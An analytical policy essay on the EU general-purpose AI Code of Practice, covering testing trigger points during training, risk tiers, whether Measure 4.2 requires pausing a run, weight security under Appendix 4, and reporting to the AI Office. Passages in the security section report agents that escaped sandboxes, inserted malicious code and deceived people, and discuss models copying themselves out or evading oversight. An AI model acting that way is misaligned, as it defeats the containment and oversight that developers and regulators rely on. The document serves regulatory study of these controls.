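The final code kept repeated testing during training and added time and inference compute as examples of trigger points. Inference compute is a useful addition because a model can become more capable without further training when it has more compute for each answer. The drafters had reasonable grounds for leaving out the figures, since companies estimate effective compute in different ways and a fixed multiple could quickly become outdated as training methods change. But the drafts gave the two- to four-fold figure only as an example, so keeping it would have bound nobody and would have given the AI Office something to compare a company's choice with.

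One change may have strengthened the forecasts. The third draft required estimates for capabilities that none of the company's released models had. The final text compares the next tier with "any of their existing models", which on its face includes unreleased ones. On that reading, a company with a powerful unreleased model would have to forecast from that model rather than from the weaker one its customers use.

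### Trigger points that companies have published

A signatory does not have to publish its trigger points. It sends its full Framework to the AI Office but publishes only a summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Many companies also have voluntary safety policies, some older than the code. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists the versions in force in November 2025. OpenAI's dated from April 2025 and Anthropic's from May, before the final code, while xAI's dated from August and Google DeepMind's from September.

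According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), Anthropic's policy required full testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of fine-tuning. Anthropic ran preliminary tests, then a comprehensive evaluation, and then decided which capabilities the model had. The comprehensive evaluation included threat modelling and attempts to elicit capabilities as an attacker would. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so its current trigger points under the code may differ.

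OpenAI's public document is much vaguer. Its chapter on risk assessment gives no interval in compute or time. It states that assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle, including during development", whereas signatories of the code promise to assess risk continuously. The process covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally and "in some cases internally". For internal deployment, the concern is that a model might circumvent oversight. The document only summarises the Framework, so OpenAI may have proper trigger points that do not appear in it, but outsiders cannot tell from it how often OpenAI tests a model in training.

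The most detailed public list was written by an organisation that trains no such models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, drafted a sample Framework that companies can adapt. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) has lighter tests at these points:

- at each doubling of effective compute;
- after each post-training phase;
- before new teams get access to the model;
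- before the model gets new tools or other abilities;
- before the company uses the model to run significant internal operations;
- when the model shows new capabilities on benchmarks.

The document leaves a blank space for each company to justify these choices. METR says it does not consider the document state of the art or sufficient to reduce risks to acceptable levels.

METR's doubling triggers a quick test, while Anthropic's fourfold increase triggered a comprehensive one, so METR's threshold is not necessarily stricter. A company could sensibly use both, with a quick test at every doubling and a comprehensive one at every second doubling.

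### A schedule for a 100-day run

Take again the company that starts a run of 3.6 × 10^25 operations on 1 April 2027 and plans to release the model on 1 October. Suppose its previous model took 9 × 10^24 operations and its new methods are twice as efficient. The new model's effective compute, as a multiple of its predecessor's, is then

(2 × operations so far) / (9 × 10^24)

At a steady pace, this multiple reaches 1 after 12.5 days, 2 after 25 days, 4 after 50 days and 8 at the end of the run. A company that tested only at each doubling would not test during the second half of the run. The second draft suggested that milestones might become more frequent later in training, which would help. In the schedule below, the company therefore also tests whenever 25 days have passed since the last test. The post-training dates are assumptions.

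| Date in 2027 | Trigger point | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 13 April | Effective compute equals the previous model's | Automated tests for the four risks, as a baseline |
| 26 April | Twice the previous model's | The same tests |
| 21 May | Four times | The same tests, with tools and some quick fine-tuning |
| 15 June | 25 days since the last test | As on 21 May |
| 10 July | Eight times; pre-training ends | As on 21 May, with more tests for loss of control |
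| 30 July | Training to follow instructions ends; more staff get access on 2 August | The same tests, plus tests for deception |
| 27 August | Reinforcement learning ends | Last lighter tests |
| 30 August to 24 September | Planned release | Evaluations for the full assessment, internal and external |
| By 1 October | Release | Decision on whether the risks are acceptable |

The evaluations for the full assessment last exactly 20 business days. That leaves a week to decide whether the risks are acceptable, which is tight if the evaluators find a problem. The code's example of an early search for outside evaluators is a public call open for 20 business days. The call would have to open by 2 August to close before the evaluations begin, and a prudent company would open it during pre-training.

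The first test falls a day after the company's deadline for confirming its Framework. Under the third draft, the company would have had to set its milestones before 1 April. The final code lets it set them during training. This makes little difference here, because the model has less effective compute than its predecessor until 13 April. It could matter if the predecessor had less effective compute or the training run were much faster.

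Suppose the company measures hacking skills as the share of test tasks the model solves, and that its Framework requires a deeper evaluation at 45%. The model scores 16% on 13 April, 26% on 26 April and 36% on 21 May, gaining ten percentage points with each doubling. If the trend continues, it will score about 42% on 15 June, pass 45% around 3 July and reach 46% by 10 July.

A company that waits for the alarm will discover this on 10 July, after pre-training has ended. If it starts a 20-business-day evaluation the following Monday, it will have the results on 6 August, after more of its staff have received access. A company that extrapolates on 21 May can see that the model will probably pass 45% before the run ends. If it starts the same evaluation on 24 May, it will have the results on 18 June, with three weeks of pre-training left.

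The early evaluation tests a weaker model, and the company would have to repeat part of it later. Capabilities also don't always improve smoothly, and a sudden jump would make the extrapolation wrong. Even so, the company would have the results in time to change the rest of the run. The third draft's look-ahead check would have required roughly this calculation at each milestone, whereas under the final code the company would have to write it into its own Framework.

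## Deciding whether to continue development

Under Commitment 4, signatories use the results of these tests to decide whether to go on developing, releasing or using a model. They judge each model against criteria for acceptable systemic risk that they set in advance. Signatories write these criteria themselves, which limits how much the commitment can constrain them during training.

### Tiers and safety margins

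Under Measure 4.1, a signatory defines tiers for each systemic risk. These are levels of risk described mainly by what a model can do. A tier for cyber-attacks, for example, might be the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. The signatory may also take account of the model's propensities (what it tends to do) or of risk estimates when defining them. For risks outside the main four, it may use other criteria if tiers aren't suitable.

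The Framework describes in general terms the safeguards the company would need at each tier, so a model in a high tier can still be acceptable if its safeguards are strong enough. The company must justify why its criteria ensure that each risk and the overall risk are acceptable.

A company must also leave a safety margin. Samwald and colleagues want the margin to allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, evaluations that missed some of what the model can do, and safeguards that fail or that people bypass. They give no figure. If a tier begins at 55% of test tasks solved, a company might treat the model as having reached it at 53%.

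The code does not define how much risk is acceptable. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces, and that nobody compels companies to disclose their judgements about what "safe" means or when to stop testing. The claim about disclosure is too strong for signatories, who must justify their criteria in the Framework and later describe in the Model Report how they decided to proceed. But Lena is right that the AI Office has to start from each company's own criteria, and that these are hard to compare.

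Even a careful company may struggle to make its tiers measurable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so a normal ninefold yearly gain in effective compute would become 81-fold. To apply this second test, Anthropic has to estimate how fast progress would have been without much help from AI. The company revised the threshold in April and again in July 2026, and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

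### Does Measure 4.2 require a pause in training?

Measure 4.2 opens with a condition. Signatories "will only proceed with the development", release or use of a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If they have determined otherwise, or can reasonably foresee that they soon will, they must take appropriate measures "prior to proceeding" so that the risks are and will remain acceptable. In particular, they must:

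- keep the model off the market, restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary;
- add safety or security mitigations;
- identify and analyse the risks again, and make a new decision about whether they are acceptable.

None of these steps expressly tells a company to stop training.

The opening sentence is nevertheless good evidence for a duty to pause. It allows a company to proceed with development only when the risks are acceptable, and continuing a training run is development on any normal reading. If the sentence could never require a company to stop a run, the word "development" would have almost no effect before release. The phrase "in particular" also suggests that the list is incomplete. Measure 7.2 supports the same reading because it requires the company to explain how it decided to proceed with development, which makes little sense unless it could have decided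 to stop.

On the other hand, the list is quite specific about release but doesn't mention a pause in training, which the drafters could easily have added. The third draft included procedures for identifying reasons to pause, but the drafters removed these. A complete halt to training could also be counterproductive, because some safety mitigations require training, such as fine-tuning a model to refuse dangerous requests.

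Measure 4.2 also creates a timing problem. A new model may get its first full assessment only shortly before release, so when training starts, nobody has determined that its risks are acceptable. Read literally, the measure would put every signatory in breach on the first day of the run. However, the glossary defines systemic risk assessment to include the decision on acceptability, and Measure 1.2 requires signatories to assess risk continuously. A signatory could therefore comply by making a provisional decision before the run, based on its forecasts, and reviewing it at each trigger point.

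Measure 4.2 probably requires a company to pause training that makes a model more capable if the company finds the risks unacceptable and cannot put adequate safeguards in place in time. It can continue training that makes the model safer. The best argument against this reading is that a clause in the third draft was later dropped, but this seems too weak to override the plain words of the opening sentence.

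The duty may seldom apply, because a model's risks depend on who can reach it. A company can argue that a model with dangerous hacking skills poses an acceptable risk while it is on a closed cluster that few people can access. Keeping a model unreleased protects well against misuse by outsiders, unless someone steals it, but much less well against loss of control. The case for a mandatory pause is therefore strongest when a test suggests that the model could evade oversight or copy itself out of the company's servers.

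### Safeguards during training

Commitment 5 requires appropriate safety mitigations throughout a model's lifecycle. Measure 5.1 lists eight examples of mitigations, and the first, filtering and cleaning the training data, has to happen earliest. A company might remove detailed instructions for growing pathogens. The code's own example is removing data that might teach a model to write out reasoning that does not reflect how it reached its answer.

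Filtering works best on data the model has not yet seen. If a test during training reveals a dangerous skill, the company can filter the remaining data, but to remove what the model has already learned it may have to go back to an earlier saved copy and repeat part of the run. Companies normally choose their data before the large pre-training run, when the model's lifecycle starts under the Commission's definition. The duty still has some effect on that choice, because a company that starts the run with unfiltered data may already lack an appropriate safeguard on the first day.

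Filtering can also remove useful knowledge. In recital (f), the signatories recognise the value of targeted methods, such as those that reduce biological risk without unduly harming a model's biomedical abilities. They accept that this precision takes more technical effort.

Several other examples in Measure 5.1 apply later in training. A company can fine-tune the model to refuse certain requests, make its written reasoning more transparent, or defend against the model subverting other safeguards. Filtering inputs and outputs, or giving access in stages, becomes relevant once people, including the company's own staff, use the model.

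The safeguards must be robust enough against attempts to defeat them, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and hostile fine-tuning. How robust they must be depends partly on the company's release strategy. If it plans to publish the parameters, anyone will be able to remove the refusals by fine-tuning, so filtering the training data matters more. A company that plans to keep the model to itself could argue for lighter safeguards, although its plans may change after training.

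### Who is responsible for research risks

Measure 8.1 requires signatories to allocate four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk. The code presumes that a company complies if it follows this arrangement, as appropriate for its risks:

| Responsibility | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee, such as a risk committee, or an independent body |
| Ownership: managing the risks | Executives who also run the activities that create them, such as the head of research |
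| Support and monitoring | An executive with no responsibility for those activities, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance: checking that the process is adequate | For example, the head of internal audit, who reports to the board or an independent body |

The head of research would therefore own the risks of a training run, and managers of particular research areas would own parts of them. The head of research has a strong interest in finishing the run, but is still a sensible choice because they know the run well and can change or stop it quickly, while the chief risk officer provides an independent view. However, Measure 8.1 does not specify who makes the decision under Measure 4.2, and it does not expressly give the chief risk officer or the board committee the power to halt training.

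The European Commission's October 2026 study of Commitment 8 identifies Measure 8.1 as the part that most needs clarification. It compares the measure with best practice in other safety-critical industries and gives companies a detailed checklist. For the measure to have practical effect, an owner of research risks should have the authority to stop a run, since they could hardly manage the risks without it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies' policies on similar criteria, including whether they provide for an executive risk officer with sufficient resources, an internal audit function and a board committee that oversees decisions about risk.

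Under Anthropic's voluntary policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on a Risk Report and any development plans that follow from it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. But they must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. The policy does not require the Responsible Scaling Officer to be independent of research, so the post may not meet the code's description of a chief risk officer.

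Measure 8.2 requires appropriate resources, including compute, for everyone with these responsibilities. This matters during training because the staff who evaluate a model may need the same chips as the staff training it.

### What companies promise about pausing

Full Frameworks are not public, so the evidence about pausing comes mostly from voluntary policies. The clearest case is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in which the company promised not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026.

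Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes another of Anthropic's reasons, which is that a company that must pause at a threshold has an incentive not to declare that its model has reached it. Measure 4.2 creates the same incentive, since signatories apply their own tiers.

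The old promise was weaker than it looked because, as Williams and Freund point out, an escape clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic will still delay in two situations, both involving models above the automated-research threshold. If it is clearly ahead, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Otherwise it would "strongly consider" a pause.

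This change does not in itself breach the code. Anthropic uses separate documents for legal requirements that go beyond its policy, and Williams and Freund note that it has published a Frontier Compliance Framework for its statutory obligations. The voluntary policy could not serve as the Framework the code requires, because it has no thresholds for cyber-attacks or harmful manipulation, two of the four risks every signatory must assess. Anthropic has still signed up to Measure 4.2, whatever the policy allows.

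However, the policy would not comply with Measure 4.2. The measure concerns the risks of the signatory's own model and has no exception for competitors, and a model does not become safer when its developer loses its lead. Anthropic could reply that one more dangerous model adds little risk if others are already available. The code allows some comparisons between models, but only with a reference model whose own risks the company has no reasonable grounds to consider unacceptable, so a reckless competitor's model would not qualify.

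Anthropic promises to acknowledge in its Risk Reports when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from the industry as a whole. If Anthropic acknowledged such risks and kept training the model, the AI Office could ask how those risks were acceptable under the code.

The code also partly addresses the problem that led Anthropic to change its policy, because every signatory accepts the same condition on development. But its effect is limited, since each signatory sets its own tiers, and Meta and the large Chinese developers have not signed.

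Anthropic has since delayed a training run on its own. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (Slashdot, 2026) reported that the company had moved pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and no incident prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had also limited its own use of a frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

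Measure 4.2 probably did not require the delay to pre-training because, on the Commission's account, the new model's lifecycle had not begun. The episode suggests that a short delay is commercially possible, but it is weak evidence about a pause of many months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants to slow AI development but still considers stopping or pausing it altogether infeasible and undesirable.

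### When the next tier is in sight

In the earlier example, the company's quick test on 21 May gave a score of 36% on hacking tasks. On 18 June, the company learns from the thorough evaluation that the copy saved on 21 May solves 46% of the tasks with proper elicitation. If the next tier begins at 55% and the safety margin is two points, the company must act at 53%.

If the score continues to rise by ten points with each doubling of effective compute, then

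score = 46 + 10 × log₂(effective compute / 4)

where effective compute is a multiple of the previous model's. The model will reach 53% on 21 June, 55% on 3 July and 56% when pre-training ends on 10 July. Suppose also that the safeguards for the new tier will not be ready until 16 July. The code does not define "soon", but three days is soon on any reading.

| Company's choice | Result | Under Measure 4.2 |
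|---|---|---|
| Pause from 21 June to 16 July | Pre-training ends on 4 August; release moves from 1 October to 26 October | Complies |
| Remove hacking material from the remaining data, which halves the rate of improvement | Final score of about 54% | Below the tier but inside the safety margin, so not enough alone |
| Continue on an isolated cluster with very few users | No delay; release waits for the safeguards | Complies only if the Framework's criteria accept this capability under these restrictions |
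| Continue and leave the problem to the final assessment | No delay | Breach, because the company foresees the problem and does nothing |

The company would probably continue development on an isolated cluster. This is defensible for hacking skills if its security is good. If the test had measured the ability to evade human oversight, the company would have a much better reason to pause.

The company could also raise the tier's threshold from 55% to 60% and continue development, because Measure 1.3 allows a signatory to update its Framework. It would have to justify the new threshold and record the reason in a changelog, and the Framework would still have to be state of the art. If the company confirmed the change on 18 June, the AI Office might not receive the update until 25 June, four days after the model had passed the old safety margin.

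## Security for unreleased models

A company that keeps training a dangerous model on a closed cluster, instead of pausing, depends on its security to keep the risk acceptable. Commitment 6 governs that security and, as written, applies earlier than anything else in the code. Signatories promise adequate cybersecurity for their models and physical infrastructure throughout the model's lifecycle, so the protection must be in place when the large pre-training run starts, regardless of any test result or report. The duty lasts until the company makes the parameters available for download or securely deletes them, whether or not it releases the model.

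Anyone who obtains a model's parameters, also called weights, can run it without the developer's safeguards. In a report on protecting model weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and needs only the model's architecture, which they might infer from the parameters, and the chips to run it. A company can add an output filter late, but it cannot get a stolen copy back, so it makes sense to secure a model before anyone knows exactly how dangerous it is.

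### The Security Goal

Under Measure 6.1, a signatory defines a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". The signatory must consider its models' current and expected capabilities.

Samwald and colleagues give a benchmark only for the non-state outsiders. It describes an operation roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals spending several months and up to EUR 1 million on an attack, with major cyber-attack infrastructure already in place but no access to the company. If the ten work for six months, the budget comes to about EUR 16,700 per person per month, so wages could use up most of it. RAND mentions an estimate of $500,000 for one unknown flaw that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser, so the group could afford one or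 two of these at most. The benchmark covers people and money but not AI tools, which let the same ten people do more. A company that ignored those tools would probably set its defences too low.

The code doesn't name states as attackers, so a company must include them in its security goal only if it expects them to attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes leading closed models as attractive targets for everyone from amateur hackers to nation-states. A frontier developer would find it hard to argue that it doesn't expect states to target it. But it must implement mitigations that meet its goal, which gives it a reason to list fewer attackers.

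Measure 6.2 allows a company to introduce the mitigations in stages as the model becomes more capable. This follows existing practice in the voluntary policies that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares, where developers commit to protect more dangerous models against more sophisticated thieves. Staging works only if each stage is ready before the model reaches the corresponding capabilities, and the requirement to consider expected capabilities supports reading the measure this way.

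### The exemption for weaker models

A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. The glossary specifies that "model" here means a single version, so the company can apply the test separately to each checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the parameters at one moment in training.

Every run starts with a network that can do almost nothing, so every run starts under the exemption. Suppose that in the earlier example the best downloadable model is as capable as the checkpoint of 26 April 2027, which has twice the previous model's effective compute. If effective compute is a fair measure of capability, then at a steady pace

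exempt share of the run = effective compute of the downloadable model / effective compute of the finished run = 2 / 8 = 25%

Commitment 6 therefore requires nothing for this model during the first 25 days. If a downloadable model had four times the previous model's effective compute, the exemption would cover half the run.

The exemption can also return once a downloadable model catches up. If the best downloadable model improves ninefold a year in effective compute, the rate that Anthropic treats as normal for the field, it will match the 21 May checkpoint on 19 August and the end-of-run checkpoint of 10 July on 12 December. Post-training would make the second date somewhat later. Even so, the duty may well end a few months after release, long before the company publishes or deletes anything.

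The exemption makes sense for theft. A thief who took the checkpoint of 26 April would get a model no better than one anyone can download for free, and would still need 2.7 × 10^25 operations to finish the run. The exemption makes less sense for sabotage, because someone may tamper with the training data before the run or in its first weeks, and the damage can persist in every later version. An intruder who gets into the network in April can also wait until July to act. A sensible company would therefore use the exempt weeks to prepare. To achieve the objective, a company that started checking for tampering only on 26 April would also have to check the data it had already used.

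It is also unclear whether a checkpoint counts as "inferior" if it scores below the downloadable model on most benchmarks but is better at something dangerous, such as hacking. Since signatories must read the code in light of its purpose, the better reading is that such a checkpoint isn't exempt.

RAND knows of at least one model, and perhaps a second, that leaked irreversibly while it was among the most advanced. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The two statements are compatible if a leak by someone with permission to hold the weights does not count as theft. If anyone can download a leaked model, the wording of the exemption seems to cover every weaker model too. This fits the exemption's logic, since secrecy no longer keeps those capabilities from anyone.

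### What Appendix 4 requires

Appendix 4 pairs each objective with one or more measures. The objectives are fixed, but a company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. It must justify the replacement in its Model Report. Appendix 4.1 lists ordinary office security measures, such as multi-factor authentication, email filtering and software updates. The other four parts are more specific to AI.

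Appendix 4.2 covers the protection of "unreleased model parameters". Read together with the commitment, this means parameters that the company has not published, including those of a model that customers already use through the company's servers. The company keeps a register of every device and location that holds a copy, and it receives an alert if someone copies the parameters to a device it does not manage. It encrypts the parameters in storage and transport with at least 256-bit security, keeps the keys on a dedicated security chip, and decrypts the parameters only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. While the model runs, the company uses confidential computing "as appropriate". This hardware isolates the parameters from the rest of the machine and can prove which software has access to them. Only staff who need to be there may enter the data centre, and the company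 regularly inspects it for intruders and unauthorised devices.

Appendix 4.3 limits access to the parameters while they are in use. The company explicitly authorises each person and program, and checks the authorisations at least every six months. It reviews the software that touches the parameters and limits how fast data can leave. This speed limit is effective because models are large. The example company's model has 4 × 10^11 parameters, which take up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes each. Through an interface limited to one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than nine days to copy them. The code sets no rate, so the company has to weigh this protection against its researchers' needs.

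Appendix 4.5 covers checks that these security measures work, including frequent attacks by the company's own testers, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, tests of staff integrity, and a security team that responds to alerts. The objective of independent outside review applies only "if internal expertise is inadequate". A company with a strong security team could therefore argue that it needs no outside reviewer, although such a team can overlook its own mistakes.

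### AI models as insiders

Appendix 4.4 sets out protections against "insider threats", which the glossary defines more broadly than usual. The term covers hostile operations by humans, AI models or AI systems with access to sensitive resources, as well as accidental leaks. The examples include senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies and a model that copies itself out of the company.

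The definition refers to "AI models", which under the glossary includes models without systemic risk. A small coding assistant, another company's model or an internal research model therefore counts as a potential insider if it can reach sensitive resources. A signatory must protect the models that the code covers against these potential insiders, even if the code does not regulate them.

The code's security duties include putting sandboxes around models, such as virtual machines that isolate the code they run, to reduce the risk that a model copies itself elsewhere. The company must also check training data for signs that a person or another model has tampered with it. METR cites a press account of an intern who tried to sabotage model training at an AI company. A model that writes training code or generates training data could have similar opportunities. The code also requires background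 checks on employees and contractors who might get access to the parameters, but it has no equivalent check for a model before the company gives it such access.

Sandboxes became a political subject in 2026, when EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen pointed to AI agents that had escaped their environments, inserted malicious code and deceived people that summer (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Such an escape is not necessarily self-exfiltration under the code, because an agent may reach outside computers while its parameters stay in the company's data centre. The code lists sandboxes as a way to stop the parameters from leaving, so a company could argue that an agent's escape concerns its safety mitigations under Commitment 5 and not its security. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) interprets the duty more broadly, to include a model that enables its own continued operation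 outside the provider's controlled environment. The distinction matters little to engineers in practice, since a sandbox that lets an agent out may also let its parameters out.

### One checkpoint from creation to deletion

The example company saves a checkpoint on 21 May 2027, when the run has four times the previous model's effective compute. The exemption ended on 26 April, so Commitment 6 applies to the checkpoint as soon as it is saved. The fine-tuning in June and the deletion in September are assumptions.

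| Date in 2027 | What happens | What the code requires |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May | The training cluster saves the checkpoint | Entry in the register; encrypted storage (4.2) |
| 22 May | The company copies it to another cluster for evaluation | Second entry in the register; encrypted transport; alerts for copies to unmanaged devices (4.2) |
| 24 May to 18 June | Evaluators test its hacking skills | Decryption only in temporary memory (4.2); authorised users and limited output (4.3); sandbox and background checks (4.4) |
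| 21 June | Researchers fine-tune a copy | The same protection for the new version; checks of the fine-tuning data (4.4) |
| 19 August | A better model becomes available for download | Nothing further: the exemption applies |
| 1 September | The company deletes every copy | Secure deletion would have ended the duty in any case |

Evaluation is the most exposed stage because people and software must interact with the decrypted parameters. Appendix 3 requires the company to consider the extra security risk from the deeper access evaluators need. Outside evaluators have a right to adequate access but are still subject to the background checks.

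The code doesn't define secure deletion. Overwriting the files would presumably qualify, and so would destroying the encryption keys if no unencrypted copy survives. The company has to find every copy first, so it could miss some if its register of where they are stored is incomplete.

None of these steps depends on a planned release, so the wording also fits a research model that the company will never sell. Whether such a model is a "model" under the code is part of the wider dispute about the code's scope. In practice, a research model often benefits anyway, because Commitment 6 also covers physical infrastructure. If the company trains it in the same data centre as a model planned for release, securing the building protects both.

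### How the code compares with RAND's levels

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers a system can probably withstand. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights and estimated which attackers could use each one. The levels are meant for training, research and internal use as well as for models on sale. The table shows the first four levels and places examples of the code's measures at the level where RAND first lists something similar.

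| Level | Attackers | Examples from Appendix 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor authentication; limits on sharing accounts |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Tracking of copies; encrypted transport; rewards for finding flaws |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make copying difficult; searches for unauthorised devices; measures against insiders |
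| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions in their standard operations | Confidential computing |

The attackers that every Security Goal must include correspond roughly to RAND's SL3, but Appendix 4 omits some of the measures RAND lists for that level. It does not require two independent layers of security, approval of sensitive access by several people, or suppliers as secure as the company. RAND makes external reviews mandatory from SL2, whereas the code makes them conditional. A company that implements only Appendix 4 may therefore fall short of its Security Goal, which Measure 6.2 requires it to meet.

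A signatory must describe in its Model Report how far its security aligns with relevant standards or guidance, and the code gives the RAND report as an example. The code does not make RAND's lists binding, and RAND does not offer them as a complete standard or a compliance regime. METR's earlier sample Framework, based mainly on the third draft of the code, set SL3 as the minimum and required SL4 or higher before a company developed a model that could substantially automate AI research.

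### What signatories report

There is little public evidence about signatories' security in 2026, partly because the code lets them omit anything that would weaken their defences from their published summaries. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that, as enforcement approached in July, OpenAI set out how its safety and security work aligns with the code. OpenAI's own account shows what it intends to do, but not whether its defences would withstand an attack by the ten professionals described in the glossary.

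Independent assessments are less favourable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers commit to protecting their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public commitment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one company's policy zero for quantitative security thresholds. That company promised to make theft "extremely difficult" for non-state attackers and eventually for states, but only once its models proved proficient in certain dangerous areas. The code also allows signatories to phase in security measures, but they must plan for the capabilities they expect rather than wait for proof.

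In August 2026 the Commission used its enforcement powers under the AI Act for the first time, to request information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests came a few weeks after a series of security incidents at large AI laboratories, and that Virkkunen did not name the companies that received them.

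### Is the standard too low or too costly?

Those who consider the standard too low can point out that a company that meets SL3 is not secure against a capable intelligence agency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. The Dutch organisation ALLAI adds in its *GPAI Code of Practice* that the risks of powerful internal models can spread beyond the company through leaks, misuse by insiders and poor safety protocols. It considers the code too reliant on existing industry practice.

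A much higher standard may not yet be achievable. METR noted in its earlier sample that companies had not yet developed security at SL4 or above. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks protecting weights from top-tier adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security. It proposes a purpose-built device that would hold the weights and offer only a few fixed functions, with no operating system to attack. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to write requirements for RAND's highest level, which is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, also disagrees with ALLAI about the starting point and judged that the chapter as a whole goes far beyond current industry practice.

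This reply explains why the code does not require SL5 today, but it doesn't justify leaving state attackers out of it. The drafters could have required each company to declare whether its defences would stop a state and, if not, what it was doing about it. They foresaw that the code would need to change quickly. In the statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they asked for emergency updates that could, in very rare cases, take effect immediately.

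The complaint about cost is also partly justified. Better security requires large investments in hardware, staff and buildings, and it slows research when fewer people can use the parameters directly. Anthropic, for example, delayed its next training run partly for security reasons. Commitment 6 has no special provision for small companies, unlike several other commitments.

However, the exemption removes the whole burden from any company whose models are weaker than one that can be downloaded for free, and that probably includes many of the smaller companies. For the rest, the cost of security looks modest compared with the value of the models they are protecting. The attackers in the benchmark spend at most EUR 1 million to steal a model that may have cost a hundred times as much to train, so a company would want to stop them even without the code.

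A different weakness concerns algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind progress in AI, which are also worth stealing. A later RAND report examines these insights, which are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and are much harder to contain than a set of files. Appendix 4 helps a little, because background checks and network security protect everything on the same systems. But a rival that learned how the example company doubled its training efficiency could build a comparable model with half the compute it would otherwise need, without stealing the parameters.

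## What the AI Office is told, and when

A signatory has to tell the AI Office about its security, its test results and its reasons for going ahead only when it releases the model. During training, the AI Office normally has only the signatory's Framework and its notice that the model will pass the compute threshold. The AI Office should also hear about any serious incidents that the signatory notices.

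### What the Framework tells the AI Office

Under Measure 1.4, a signatory gives the AI Office its full Framework within five business days of confirming it, and does the same for every update. A Framework counts as confirmed once it has the approvals the company's own procedures require. The company in the running example confirms its Framework on Monday, 12 April 2027, so the AI Office must have it by 19 April, 18 days into the training run.

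The Framework's trigger points and forecasts help officials work out when to ask questions. But the Framework describes processes and contains no results for the model in training. An official reading it could learn that the company will test hacking skills when the model's effective compute reaches four times its predecessor's, but not that the model scored 36% on that test.

Measure 1.3 also requires the company to produce a written assessment of whether its Framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it. The assessment covers how the company expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months, and it lists any departures from the Framework with the reasons for them. The company must carry it out at least every 12 months after release, or earlier if, for instance, it is about to change how it develops models in a way that could make a risk unacceptable.

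The company does not have to send this assessment to the AI Office. Measure 1.4 requires it to send only the Framework and its updates, so if it finds that it skipped two tests but leaves the Framework unchanged, it does not have to send anything. Officials could still ask about it, because signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their risk management and show them on request.

### The months without a report

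The table continues the earlier example, in which the company finds in June that its model will soon reach a new tier for cyber-attacks and moves development to an isolated cluster.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | What the company must send |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March | Last day to notify the Commission | Notice with the compute estimate |
| 12 April | The company confirms its Framework | The Framework, by 19 April |
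| 21 May | The model scores 36% on the quick hacking test | Nothing |
| 18 June | A thorough evaluation puts the same checkpoint at 46% | Nothing |
| 21 June | The model enters the safety margin and moves to the isolated cluster | Nothing, unless the company changes its Framework |
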